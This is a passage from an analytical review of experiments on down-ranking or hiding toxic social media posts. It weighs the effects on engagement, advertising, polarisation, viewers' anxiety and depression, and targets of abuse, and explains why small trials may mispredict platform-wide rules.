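Stray and colleagues report that, across all five feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, while daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X. But they give identical time figures for the two bridging feeds alone, so the time figures reported for all five feeds seem to leave out the other three. A simple average of the five feeds' results gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

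In the feed that moved toxic posts down, each post's score was its total for six bridging qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, minus a score for qualities such as insult, threat, fearmongering and moral outrage. The extension then sorted the first 50 or so posts by this score, regardless of the platform's own order. On average, a post moved about 15 places in a list of 50. Posts moved about as far in the feed that only moved bridging posts up.

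Users whose feeds penalised toxic posts as well as moving bridging posts up spent only 0.06 fewer minutes on Facebook and 0.03 fewer on Reddit, and 0.33 more on X, than users whose feeds only moved bridging posts up. Most of the drop in time on Facebook also occurred without the penalty. Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations more with the penalty, but Stray and colleagues note that the two feeds' effects on polarisation were not statistically distinguishable.

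The comparison probably understates the effect of down-ranking, because a feed that moves respectful posts up already moves abusive ones down. Stray and colleagues plan to report their measurements of toxic exposure in a later paper, so it is not yet known how much either feed reduced it.

### Did the altered feeds avoid a loss of engagement?

A critic can dispute the paper's subtitle, which refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", because time spent fell on two of the three platforms. The gain on X does not benefit Meta, which owns Facebook. A minute of use also brings in different amounts of advertising revenue on the two platforms. In the 2022 experiment, people saw about 0.6 advertisements per minute on Facebook and 0.4 on Twitter. At that year's prices, a minute brought in about 0.40 cents on Facebook and 0.07 cents on Twitter.

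The experiment also does not show what happened to advertising. Its extension left advertisements in their places in the feed, so the number people saw depended on how far they scrolled, and a software fault made the early counts of posts viewed on Facebook unreliable. If the number of advertisements people saw fell three times as much as time spent, as it did in 2022, a 7% drop in time would mean they saw about a fifth fewer advertisements.

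In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Ranking Challenge's organisers argue that a platform can reduce polarisation without losing engagement, and that the benefit would last as long as the new ranking did. One-off exercises, such as a quiz or a conversation, reduce polarisation more at first (by 5.4 points on average), but the effect wears off. The organisers also expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted the new ranking, because less polarised people share less polarising material and journalists and politicians would adapt to the change.

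The increase in time spent on X matters most to their argument. Kalra's model assumes that platforms have found the ranking that maximises engagement. If outsiders with a browser extension could increase time on X while making its feed calmer, at least one large platform had not found that ranking.

However, this rise depends on a small number of heavy users, so the evidence for it is weaker than its statistical significance suggests. Before the experiment, participants who used X spent an average of 5.8 minutes a day on it, but the median was 0.2 minutes. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the rise disappeared.

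The groups also differed by chance at the start. X users in the control group spent 6.5 minutes a day on the platform, compared with 5.6 in the five treated groups. This 0.9-minute gap is larger than the effect of any feed. If some people in the control group were having an unusually busy fortnight, their use would have fallen back afterwards, and the treated groups would have seemed to gain. On Facebook the treated groups started higher, so the same process would have exaggerated their loss. This can't explain all the results, because time on Reddit doesn't fit the pattern and one of the five feeds reduced time on X by half a minute.

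Polarisation also fell only slightly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, which was significant only at the 10% level. About half of this narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The result of about 2 points on X in the summer of 2024 is not directly comparable, because it measured only feelings towards the other party.

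### Why the losses of engagement differ

The results differ less than the headlines about them do. The next table compares how hiding toxic posts in 2022 and moving them down in 2024 affected time spent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Toxic posts hidden, 2022 | Bridging posts up, toxic posts down, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −9% (−15% to −4%) | −7% (−11% to −2%) |
| Twitter, later X | −1% (−10% to +7%) | +16% (+10% to +22%) |

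The two experiments had consistent results on Facebook. On Twitter, the first found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out either a serious loss or a moderate gain from hiding toxic posts. Twitter also changed owners between the two experiments and has since changed its recommender system, so its feed may have been easier to improve on in 2024 than in 2022.

Hiding a post is a stronger measure than moving it. In 2022, the toxic posts stayed hidden however long people scrolled. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension reordered only the first 50 or so posts, so a toxic post could fall no further than the end of that group. Someone who scrolled through 100 posts saw the same ones as before in a different order. The rule mainly protected people on short visits, while the heaviest users, who might have felt the absence of toxic posts most, could still reach them.

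The choice of which posts to target also matters. A toxicity threshold catches insults on any subject, including those in comment sections, which the 2022 extension also filtered. Piccardi and colleagues moved only political posts in the main feed, so their rule left ordinary rudeness in place, such as in arguments about sport.

The posts that replace toxic ones can also attract or bore people. When the 2022 extension hid a post, the next one in the platform's order took its place. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, posts with personal stories and signs of curiosity moved to the top, and they may hold some people's attention as well as insults do. The feed that replaced political posts with ones both parties would value reduced the time people spent on X by about 17%, but did not measurably reduce it on Facebook. A law that requires platforms to show fewer toxic posts, without covering what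 they show instead, could therefore have quite different effects on two companies that comply equally well.

### Content that is harmful and still engaging

In Kalra's model, lost engagement is a sign that a rule has harmed users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject this inference. Their 2024 companion paper models content that makes users worse off but keeps them on the platform longer. This can happen when toxic posts make extra time there more attractive. For example, a user may wish she had never seen an insult but, having seen it, want to read the comments and perhaps reply.

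A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let h be the toxic share of the feed, which the platform chooses, and t the minutes a user spends there, which she chooses. Her welfare, meaning how well off she is by her own standards, is:

Welfare = (20 + 20h) × t − t²/2 − D × h

The first term is the benefit she gets from her time on the platform, and toxic posts raise it a little by making her curious. The second is what she gives up by not doing something else, which grows as she stays longer. The third is the distress of seeing toxic posts at all, and D is how much they upset her. She can't undo that distress by leaving early, so it doesn't affect how long she stays. Her best choice is always t = 20 + 20h.

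| Toxic share of the feed | Minutes | Welfare if D = 600 | Welfare if D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 21 | 190.5 | 205.5 |
| 10% | 22 | 182 | 212 |

As the feed becomes more toxic, a user with D = 600 and a user with D = 300 make exactly the same choices and spend more time on it, but the first is worse off and the second is better off. The user with D = 600 doesn't quit because even the worst feed in the table is better for her than none. A platform that records only minutes can't tell the two users apart, and neither can a regulator who treats a fall in engagement as proof that a rule has hurt users.

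The survey experiment suggests that a rule that hides both hateful posts and posts with swear words could help users in the first case but spoil some harmless fun in the second. Participants who saw the hateful post rated the posts less entertaining than those who saw its mild version (24 against 35 out of 100), but were more likely to open the comments. Those who saw the post with the swear word rated the posts slightly more entertaining than those who saw the polite version (39 against 34).

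### When advertisers give a platform reason to act

A platform that earns its money from advertising can lose engagement and still gain revenue if advertisers will pay more to appear in a calmer feed:

Revenue = advertisements shown × price per advertisement

If a rule cuts the number of advertisements by a fraction f, the price per advertisement has to rise by 1/(1 − f) − 1 to keep revenue the same. That is a 37% rise for the 27% fall on Facebook and a 6% rise for the 6% fall on Twitter.

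Advertisers might pay more because they don't want customers to associate their brands with abuse. They can act on this concern only if they know what appears beside their ads, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research showing that companies often don't know they are advertising next to misinformation. A platform might also be able to charge more because it has less advertising space to sell. But if advertisers can easily buy space elsewhere, the price won't rise much.

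Twitter's change of owner in 2022 gives a rough idea of how strongly advertisers react to toxicity. Many said they were worried about their brands, and the average price per thousand advertisements fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take the recovery as a hint that advertisers don't react much to toxicity. But if toxicity alone had caused the 61% fall, it would have cost Twitter far more than hiding toxic posts could. The episode is weak evidence for either view because nobody has separated the effect of toxicity from everything else that changed at the company.

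Advertisers' preferences are most likely to be enough to make a platform hide harmful posts when those posts are rare and shocking. Hiding the one tweet in 345 that is hateful would probably reduce engagement very little, and a single screenshot of a well-known brand beside such a tweet can start a boycott. Ordinary rudeness is much more common and embarrasses advertisers less, so hiding it would reduce engagement more and do less to keep advertisers.

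Hiding ordinary rudeness also benefits others who pay the platform nothing for it. Readers gain when users write posts that are less toxic, and in the 2022 experiment some of the users' time went to other websites. A company that considers only its own revenue will therefore do less about toxic posts than would be best for everyone, even if its advertisers want it to do more.

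## Weighing the effects on users and on the people attacked

A rule that reduces exposure to toxic posts affects viewers, whose feeds it changes, and targets, whom the posts insult or threaten. Many users are both. Targets can suffer from posts they never see, for example if a reader attacks them in the street. Almost all the experiments measure effects on viewers, and one found that hiding toxic posts made viewers more anxious and depressed.

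### Anxiety and depression after toxic posts disappear

For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, during the 2024 American election campaign and in the summer of 2025. A browser extension hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33 from 60% of participants. Another 20% kept their ordinary feeds, and the remaining 20% had random posts hidden at a similar rate. The random group helps show whether people miss toxic posts or dislike losing posts of any kind.

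Participants filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before the experiment and again after six weeks. They reported how often in the previous two weeks they had had symptoms such as trouble relaxing, poor sleep or feeling like a failure. The analysis covers 664 people. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic posts | 95% confidence interval |
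|---|---|---|
| All symptoms combined (standard deviations) | +0.15 | +0.05 to +0.25 |
| Anxiety score, from 0 to 21 | +0.7 | +0.2 to +1.3 |
| Depression score, from 0 to 24 | +0.9 | +0.3 to +1.5 |
| People with at least moderate anxiety or depression (percentage points) | +12 | +5 to +19 |
| Loneliness (standard deviations, second wave only) | +0.34 | +0.12 to +0.56 |

The combined effect was a rise in symptoms about a third as large as the improvement that another trial found after four weeks with a mindfulness app. Hiding random posts had no significant effect. When the researchers compared the treated group only with people who had random posts hidden from them, the rise was slightly larger, at 0.20 standard deviations. Symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher in a follow-up survey after twelve weeks, though fewer people answered it.

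Participants apparently didn't notice what the extension was doing, since treated people were no more likely than the others to report that their experience of social media had changed. They therefore probably weren't reacting to the idea of being censored. They also didn't report switching to their phones, where the extension didn't work.

### Why might people miss toxic posts?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts make readers feel less alone, because an angry exchange shows that other people are around and care about the same things, and that hiding such exchanges makes the feed feel emptier. The rise in loneliness is the most direct evidence for this. Anger and the fear of missing out didn't change significantly.

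The effect was also larger where posts were more likely to come from people the user knew. Symptoms rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 among those who mainly used X, but by only 0.01 among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know each other. Among Facebook and X users, the effect grew with the share of posts from ordinary personal accounts. The researchers had to guess which accounts these were. They counted an unverified account with few likes as a "peer" if it appeared in only one participant's feed, but an obscure stranger's account could also meet those criteria.

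Political loyalty may matter too, since symptoms rose among Democrats and Republicans but hardly at all among independents. When a toxic political post clearly favoured one party, it was usually the reader's own, so the extension was often hiding attacks on the other party from the reader's own side. Hiding such attacks can explain only a small part of the effect on Facebook, where about 9% of toxic posts were political and roughly half of those favoured the reader's party.

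People may also feel better about themselves when they see others behave badly. Treated participants rated their own qualities less favourably compared with other people's, but this result was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

The loneliness result is less secure than its size suggests. The researchers added the loneliness questions in October 2024, after the first wave had shown an unexpected rise in symptoms. Only 171 people, all in the second wave, answered them both before the experiment and after six weeks. People in the first wave answered them only at twelve weeks, and the difference between the groups was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant. Combining the two waves gives a difference of 0.21. The survey also accidentally left out the question about feeling isolated, one of the three in the standard loneliness scale.

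People whose feeds contained more toxic posts had more posts hidden from them. If the explanation is right, they should have lost more company and their symptoms should have risen more than other people's. Their symptoms did not rise more, perhaps because they were less attached to the posts they lost. Until someone explains this result, a regulator can't assume that a rule hiding half as many posts would do half as much harm.

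### How far can a regulator rely on the result?

The experiment enrolled 1,394 participants instead of the planned 2,578 because advertising for them cost more than expected. About half of those enrolled dropped out before the six-week survey or never used the extension. Dropout was about equal in the treated and control groups, so it probably didn't cause the difference between them. But small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The researchers' preregistered method gives a rise of 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.15.

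The rise of 12 percentage points in moderate symptoms deserves more caution. The researchers hadn't planned to report it, and it depends partly on how they converted the depression score, which lowered the cutoff from 10 points to 9. With a cutoff of 10, the rise is 9 percentage points. The rise is also surprisingly large given how little the average changed. On the depression questionnaire alone, the share of people above the lower cutoff rose by 10 percentage points. Judging by scores before the experiment, adding 0.9 points to everyone's score would have moved only 6% or 7% of people above that cutoff.

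Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The rise in symptoms remained significant after the researchers corrected for 16 outcomes, including the political ones from a companion study that used the same survey.

The participants were also unusual, since they did about 60% of their social media use on a computer and agreed to install an extension. Their average age was 41, and the study did not examine teenagers separately, though many of the new laws are meant to protect them.

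Other experiments don't clearly confirm or contradict the result. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being when they analysed the five altered feeds together. Their questionnaire covers good feelings, such as being cheerful and calm, so it might not detect a rise in symptoms. But one of its five items is about waking up rested, so it could have picked up sleep problems, which were among the symptoms that rose most in the mental-health experiment. The difference between the two experiments' feeds probably matters more, because none of the five was designed to hide toxic posts and only one deliberately moved them down.

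That feed also made people more trusting of others in general. Across all five feeds, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The decline was not significant for the feed that moved toxic posts down. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile political posts down made people less angry and sad while the change was in place.

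In the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being or on how much people valued having the extension for another month. Too few participants answered those questions to rule out an effect of the size found later.

The mental-health experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding all toxic posts does not make viewers much happier. It is weaker evidence that a down-ranking rule would harm them, because viewers can still scroll down to the posts the rule moves.

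### What would people ask to be paid to read more toxic posts?

In a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic posts drew 18% more clicks on the comments than milder versions did. Clicks can't show whether toxic posts please people or merely make them curious, so the researchers also asked participants, after they had typed out two practice posts, how much they would want to be paid to type out 100 more. The person who asked for the least would get the job and be paid the second-lowest amount anyone had asked for, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

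Seeing a toxic post did not lower the amount of money people asked for, which suggests that they didn't enjoy the posts that drew them in. People who had typed a post declaring hatred of Black people asked for $0.62 more than those who had typed the mild version, on an average of about $13.60. For an insult with a swear word, people asked for only $0.03 more than for the polite version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

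This suggests that hateful posts can attract clicks from people who would rather avoid them, while swearing bothers readers much less. The evidence is weak, though. The $0.62 was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a pilot study, or when they counted only people who had answered every question about the instructions correctly. The $0.59 gap between the two kinds of post could also be due to chance. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues keep the finding about curiosity in the abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision but no longer mention users' welfare there.

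The price also applies to a paid task in which people must read every word. Someone scrolling through a feed can skip a hateful post in a second, which reduces the harm to them, but the post might upset them more if they see it on a bad day.

### When people know that a filter is on

Participants in the browser experiments didn't know that the extension was hiding toxic posts. Under a law, users would probably hear about the change, and many might choose it themselves. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026) found that this can alter how users judge their feeds. The study showed all respondents identical posts from an invented platform, but offered half of them a filter against toxic political content.

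People who were offered a filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who had not been offered it. Alqabandi and colleagues suggest that the choice raised people's expectations, so they judged the posts more strictly. Some may also have given harsh ratings to teach the system what to remove.

Because the posts were identical, the experiment measured the effect of offering a filter, not the effect of actual filtering. The researchers also had to decide which people without the offer were similar to those who chose the filter, and people who want a filter may be more sensitive to hostility in ways that are hard to match. A follow-up experiment avoided part of this problem by changing the posts. People who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mixture of positive and negative posts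 did, perhaps because a mildly sharp remark stands out more with nothing worse beside it.

A regulator who asks users whether their feeds have become less hostile could therefore get the wrong answer. Complaints might rise after a rule has worked, because people are less used to abuse. Measuring how many toxic posts users see avoids this problem. The results also suggest that offering a filter can please users without making the posts they read seem kinder.

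### Evidence on the people attacked

None of these experiments followed people who were being attacked to see whether their lives improved. The closest evidence concerns members of groups that are often attacked. The mental-health experiment compared white men with a single group of women and people who were not white, and there was no significant difference in how hiding toxic posts affected their symptoms. Hiding the posts also didn't change how much discrimination participants thought there was. In the survey experiment, 46% of participants belonged to an ethnic or sexual minority, and they did not respond significantly differently from the others.

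These are weak tests of how much the people attacked benefit. A post that insults women in general is different from one that gives a woman's name and address. The mental-health experiment also didn't change direct messages, and it hid posts only from its participants, so if one of them was under attack, everyone else could still read the abuse and join in.

A platform-wide rule could help targets by reducing the number of attackers. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts. The most important possible benefit is less violence, but most of the evidence for it comes from outside these experiments.

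Some of that evidence comes from *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz's study of attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees on Facebook rose, attacks increased more in towns where more people used the platform, and this link weakened during local internet and Facebook outages. The outages make the study more convincing than a simple comparison of towns because they interrupted Facebook use for reasons unrelated to users' opinions.

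From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they failed to remove illegal posts, including incitement to hatred, soon after users complained. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that after the law took effect, hate crimes against refugees fell more in places where far-right social media use was common than in places where it was less common. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite this study as strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can prevent violence, and stress that their own results are no reason to abandon moderation.

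However, the law was not assigned to towns at random. The comparison could overstate the law's effect if attacks were already falling faster in far-right areas for another reason, such as fewer refugees arriving.

### Would down-ranking prevent violence as removal might?

NetzDG required removal, which does several things that down-ranking does only partly or not at all.

| How removal could reduce violence | What down-ranking would do |
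|---|---|
| Fewer people come across the post | The same, for people who stop scrolling before they reach it |
| The author learns that the post broke the law and becomes more careful | Little, unless the author notices the smaller audience |
| People looking for hateful posts can't find them | Nothing, if the posts still appear in searches and on profiles |
| People planning an attack lose a place to meet | Little, if they already follow one another |

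As Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out, most studies of moderation can't separate the effect of seeing fewer posts from the effect of punishing their authors. Down-ranking could achieve much of the fall in hate crimes if casual readers seeing less incitement caused it, but would achieve little if the fall came mainly from authors becoming more careful. The German evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Violence is also rare, and the few people likely to commit it may be among those most willing to scroll down or search for hateful posts.

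Removal laws and down-ranking rules usually cover different posts. Germany's NetzDG applied to illegal content, while a toxicity threshold mostly catches ordinary rudeness. A fall in violence after platforms removed incitement is therefore not evidence that down-ranking posts that contain swear words would make anyone safer.

### How the verdict depends on whose harm counts

A regulator who considers only viewers has little reason to hide all toxic posts and some reason not to. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues converted the rise in symptoms into a loss of quality of life, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The average treated person lost 0.0195 on this scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0048 to 0.0297. Using people's own incomes to value the loss, they put it at about $158 per person over six weeks. The researchers warn against simply subtracting that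 figure from the benefits of moderation, because it leaves out everyone except the viewers.

The figure can still be used to calculate how much the users attacked would have to gain for a rule to break even. If the rule hid toxic posts from everyone and each user lost as much as the viewers did, the combined gains of the users attacked would have to equal the combined loss of all users.

| Share of users under attack | Gain each would need, main estimate | Gain each would need, lowest plausible loss |
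|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If 2% of users are under attack and viewers lose as much as in the main estimate, the rule would make up for that loss only by turning lives barely worth living into lives of full health, which is not believable. If 30% are under attack and viewers lose the lowest plausible amount, each person attacked would need to gain only about as much as the average viewer lost in the main estimate. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends on the true loss to viewers and the number of people whom the abuse seriously harms, and nobody knows either number well.

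If the main estimate is right, preventing the killing of someone with 40 healthy years ahead would make up for six weeks of the average loss to about 18,000 viewers. On a platform with 10 million users, a rule would have to prevent more than 500 such killings every six weeks to offset that loss by reducing violence alone. Because a small effect on each viewer can outweigh almost anything when it applies to millions of people, it is important to repeat the mental-health experiment with a larger sample before using its result this way.

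Many people would object to adding up gains and losses this way. They would argue that a person's safety from threats shouldn't depend on how many others enjoy reading the threats, and that the comfort of feeling superior to rude strangers deserves little weight. On that view, a rule can be right even if viewers lose more in total than targets gain. But depression is also a serious harm, and viewers who become depressed have done nothing to deserve it.

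A rule that covered only hateful posts would reduce the conflict. Such posts are rare, so most viewers would hardly notice a difference in their feeds. Targets would lose protection from ordinary insults but keep it against attacks on their race or religion. The survey experiment offers modest support for treating hatred and swearing differently. The mental-health experiment doesn't test this idea, because the extension hid ordinary rude posts from every treated participant, whether or not it also hid posts that described opponents as less than human.

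Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose other changes, which mostly favour viewers. Platforms could cover toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, let users set their own thresholds, or moderate posts by friends and acquaintances more lightly than those by public figures. A warning would leave viewers in control, but a target's neighbours could still read a false accusation about her with one click. Moderating acquaintances more lightly would let viewers keep the company they seem to miss, but it would also protect school bullies, whose victims usually know them.

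## Judging whether a small trial predicts the effect of a platform-wide rule

A law would change the feeds of everyone on a platform, but the trials changed very few. TipTop gave its random feed to 1% of its users, and the browser extensions reached a few thousand volunteers at most. Trials this small show how people respond when their own feeds change and everything else stays the same, including their friends, the people who write the posts, the recommender system and rival apps. Under a platform-wide rule, these would change too.

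### Spillovers between users

A spillover is an effect that treating some users has on people outside the treated group. The best evidence of one comes from the 2022 browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic posts, so their followers had fewer insults to read. In a small trial, hardly any of a participant's friends are treated, so participants get almost none of this benefit from one another.

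Kalra's sharing equation gives a rough idea of how much a small trial could miss. Suppose a rule hides half of all toxic posts, and θ is 0.25 for what people write, which is about what the 2022 results imply. Measured against the level before the rule:

Toxic posts seen = 0.5 × toxic posts written

Toxic posts written = (toxic posts seen)^0.25

If the rule applies to everyone, the number of toxic posts users see settles at 0.5^(1/0.75), or about 40%, of its old level. The table shows the effect on a user who used to see 100 toxic posts.

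| Share of users under the rule | Seen by a treated user | Seen by a control user | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| 100% | 40 | No control group | Cannot be measured |

Comparing the two groups gives a reduction of 50% however large the trial is, because both groups read posts by the same authors. The full rule would produce a reduction of 60%.

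The example assumes that all users write posts and respond the same way, which probably exaggerates the spillover. On TipTop the spillover would be close to zero, because influencers write most of the posts and few users follow one another. Kalra therefore has good reason to think that the treated users didn't affect the control group. But TipTop's users forward posts to WhatsApp, and the experiment didn't track the friends who received fewer toxic posts.

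Spillovers could also make a small trial understate the loss of engagement. People return to Facebook or X partly to see replies from friends. If those friends all use the platform a little less, there are fewer replies to see. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate these effects.

### Creators change what they post

Suppose a rule halves the views an author's abusive posts get from each user it applies to. In a trial on 1% of users, she loses about 0.5% of the views on those posts and probably doesn't notice. When the rule applies to everyone, she loses half. If she then tones down her posts or stops posting, the rule will reduce exposure to abuse more than expected from the trial, but if she learns to phrase her insults so that the classifier misses them, it will reduce exposure less.

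Most of the work on how creators respond is theoretical. *Clickbait vs. Quality* models creators who decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks that attract engagement. It analyzes the Nash equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement if the supply of posts is fixed, but it can produce less than ranking by quality once creators respond. The supply is nearly fixed in a small trial, so the trial may overstate how much engagement a platform would lose in the long run by giving engagement less weight in its ranking.

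According to the same model, regulators who make tricks harder for creators to use could lower the average quality of what users consume. Creators who use tricks must also offer some quality to keep users from leaving, so those who give up the tricks have less need to put effort into quality.

*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models how often creators post when users' attention is divided among them according to the merit and number of their posts. A recommender system designed only to satisfy users can make creators less willing to post, which reduces engagement later. A rule that favours the best posts could therefore do well in a trial and still leave the platform with fewer posts to show a year later. The paper suggests adjusting how often the system tries out posts other than those it currently ranks highest.

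Some authors also want to provoke people. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models moderation first assuming that hostile reactions discourage all creators, then assuming that toxic creators enjoy them. Moderation still gives the other creators more reach in the second case, but more toxic content survives than in the first. A down-ranking rule could have the same weakness, since an author who wants angry replies may be content with a smaller audience that still provides them.

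These models give conflicting predictions, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether a trial's estimate is too high or too low. Kalra's trial treated 1% of users, which left creators' incentives unchanged. Kalra counts this as a strength because the results then reflect only users' choices, but it also means the trial doesn't measure how creators would respond to a platform-wide rule, which a regulator needs to know to predict the rule's effect.

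### The recommender system retrains

A recommender system learns from what users do, so a change to the feed can alter later recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the scores of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, each of whom got at most one boosted clip.

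Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75%. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. On their account, the clips supplied the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more related videos. In support of this, the treated users' feeds shifted towards subjects that often appear alongside celebrity videos. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change significantly.

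The rise in use is better established than the explanation. The campaign increased the share of users who received a clip by only 16 percentage points. To produce the average rise, each extra person reached would have had to add late-night use equal to about 90% of the average user's, a large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds. Celebrity entertainment also grew only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations, and the extra late-night use may have changed the mix of videos people were offered.

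Luo and colleagues leave the down-ranking of harmful posts to future research, and existing evidence conflicts on whether it changes what platforms later recommend. In the 2022 extension experiment, the platforms kept offering treated users equally toxic posts. In the YouTube study with automated test accounts, down-ranking reduced later harmful recommendations. This may be because the extension's users also had phones, where the platforms could still observe their old habits. A rule that covered every device would remove that source of information, so it might change recommendations more than the extension did.

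Retraining can also bias the trial itself, because treated and control users usually supply data to the same system. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a trial that showed people in some countries more new content. People in the control countries also began to watch more new content, especially where their tastes overlapped most with those of the treated countries. The system had apparently learned from the treated countries' data which new content to recommend elsewhere. The evidence is only correlational, but such leakage would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

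Shared data can make the worse system look better. Suppose users like 5% of the songs they are shown and 8% of the jokes. One system starts with songs and doesn't experiment, so on its own it earns likes on 5% of posts. Another shows random posts 10% of the time, half of them songs and half jokes. It soon learns that jokes do better and shows them the rest of the time, earning likes on 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 7.85% of posts. If the two systems share data during a trial, the first also learns that jokes do better. It then shows only jokes and earns likes on 8% of posts, more than the second.

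| Likes per post shown | No random posts | 10% random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Each system alone on the platform | 5% | 7.85% |
| Both in one trial, sharing data | 8% | 7.85% |

In the trial, the system without random posts learns about jokes from the other system's users, without losing engagement by showing random posts itself. A regulator testing a rule that required random posts would therefore conclude that the rule reduced engagement, although applying it to the whole platform would increase engagement.

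*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal can happen with simple learning algorithms when the worse one experiments too little. The trial still picks the better algorithm if the worse one experiments too much. Large platforms already experiment, so a complete reversal is less likely in practice than in the example.

### Displacement to other platforms

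A trial that records only one platform will overstate the fall in people's total exposure if they see toxic posts elsewhere instead.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked whether users moved to other sites by recording their time on 38 related websites that the extension didn't alter. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on these sites, a rise of 22%, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. Their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell by about 2.3 minutes in total, so nearly 80% of the lost time may have gone to the other sites, though the estimates behind this figure are uncertain. On Twitter, at least, people don't seem to have switched to their phones, since they also posted fewer tweets from the mobile app.

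In Kalra's survey of more than 8,000 TipTop users, treated users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms, while those who had seen few did not. The survey relied on people's memories, and its telephone rounds began only after the random feed had ended.

Neither study measured how toxic the posts on the other platforms were. Kalra's averages can still show how much displacement it would take to cancel the benefit of the random feed:

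1. Control users saw about 19 toxic posts in about 7 hours on TipTop, or 2.7 an hour.
2. Treated users saw 5 fewer toxic posts and spent 2.5 fewer hours there.
3. If all 2.5 hours went to an equally toxic app, they would see 2.5 × 2.7, or about 7, toxic posts on it.
4. They would then see about 2 more toxic posts in total than the control group.

The benefit disappears when about three quarters of the lost time (5 ÷ 6.8 = 74%) goes to the other app. This assumes that people see toxic posts there at TipTop's usual hourly rate, and that those who move are similar to the average user. The next table relaxes the first assumption.

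| The other app, compared with TipTop | Toxic posts seen there if all the time moves | Share of lost time that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Half as toxic | 3.4 | Even 100% would not |
| Equally toxic | 6.8 | 74% |
| Twice as toxic | 13.6 | 37% |

The confidence interval for the fall in time spent runs from 1.4 to 3.7 hours. If the fall was 1.4 hours, users could spend all of that time on an equally toxic app without cancelling the benefit. If it was 3.7 hours, spending about half of it on such an app would cancel the benefit.

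The result also depends on counting hours instead of posts. The calculation in hours assumes that treated users would view about 87 posts elsewhere in the 2.5 hours, TipTop's normal pace. But they viewed only about 35 fewer posts on TipTop. If they viewed 35 posts elsewhere, and 7.6% were toxic as in the ordinary feed, they would see fewer than 3 toxic posts there, and nearly half of the benefit would remain.

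Displacement to other sites matters less for a rule that affects only toxic posts. Participants in the 2022 experiment spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook alone, so an extra 1.8 minutes on equally toxic sites would have exposed them to at most an eighth as many toxic posts as the extension hid. TipTop's random feed reduced use far more for each toxic post avoided.

A rule that covered all the large platforms would leave people with fewer alternatives to switch to. A trial on one platform would therefore overestimate how many people would move elsewhere and how much engagement each company would lose.

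### Effects that grow or fade over months

A short trial will understate the loss of engagement if people gradually use the platform less, and overstate it if they later get used to the new feed or the recommender system finds other posts they like.

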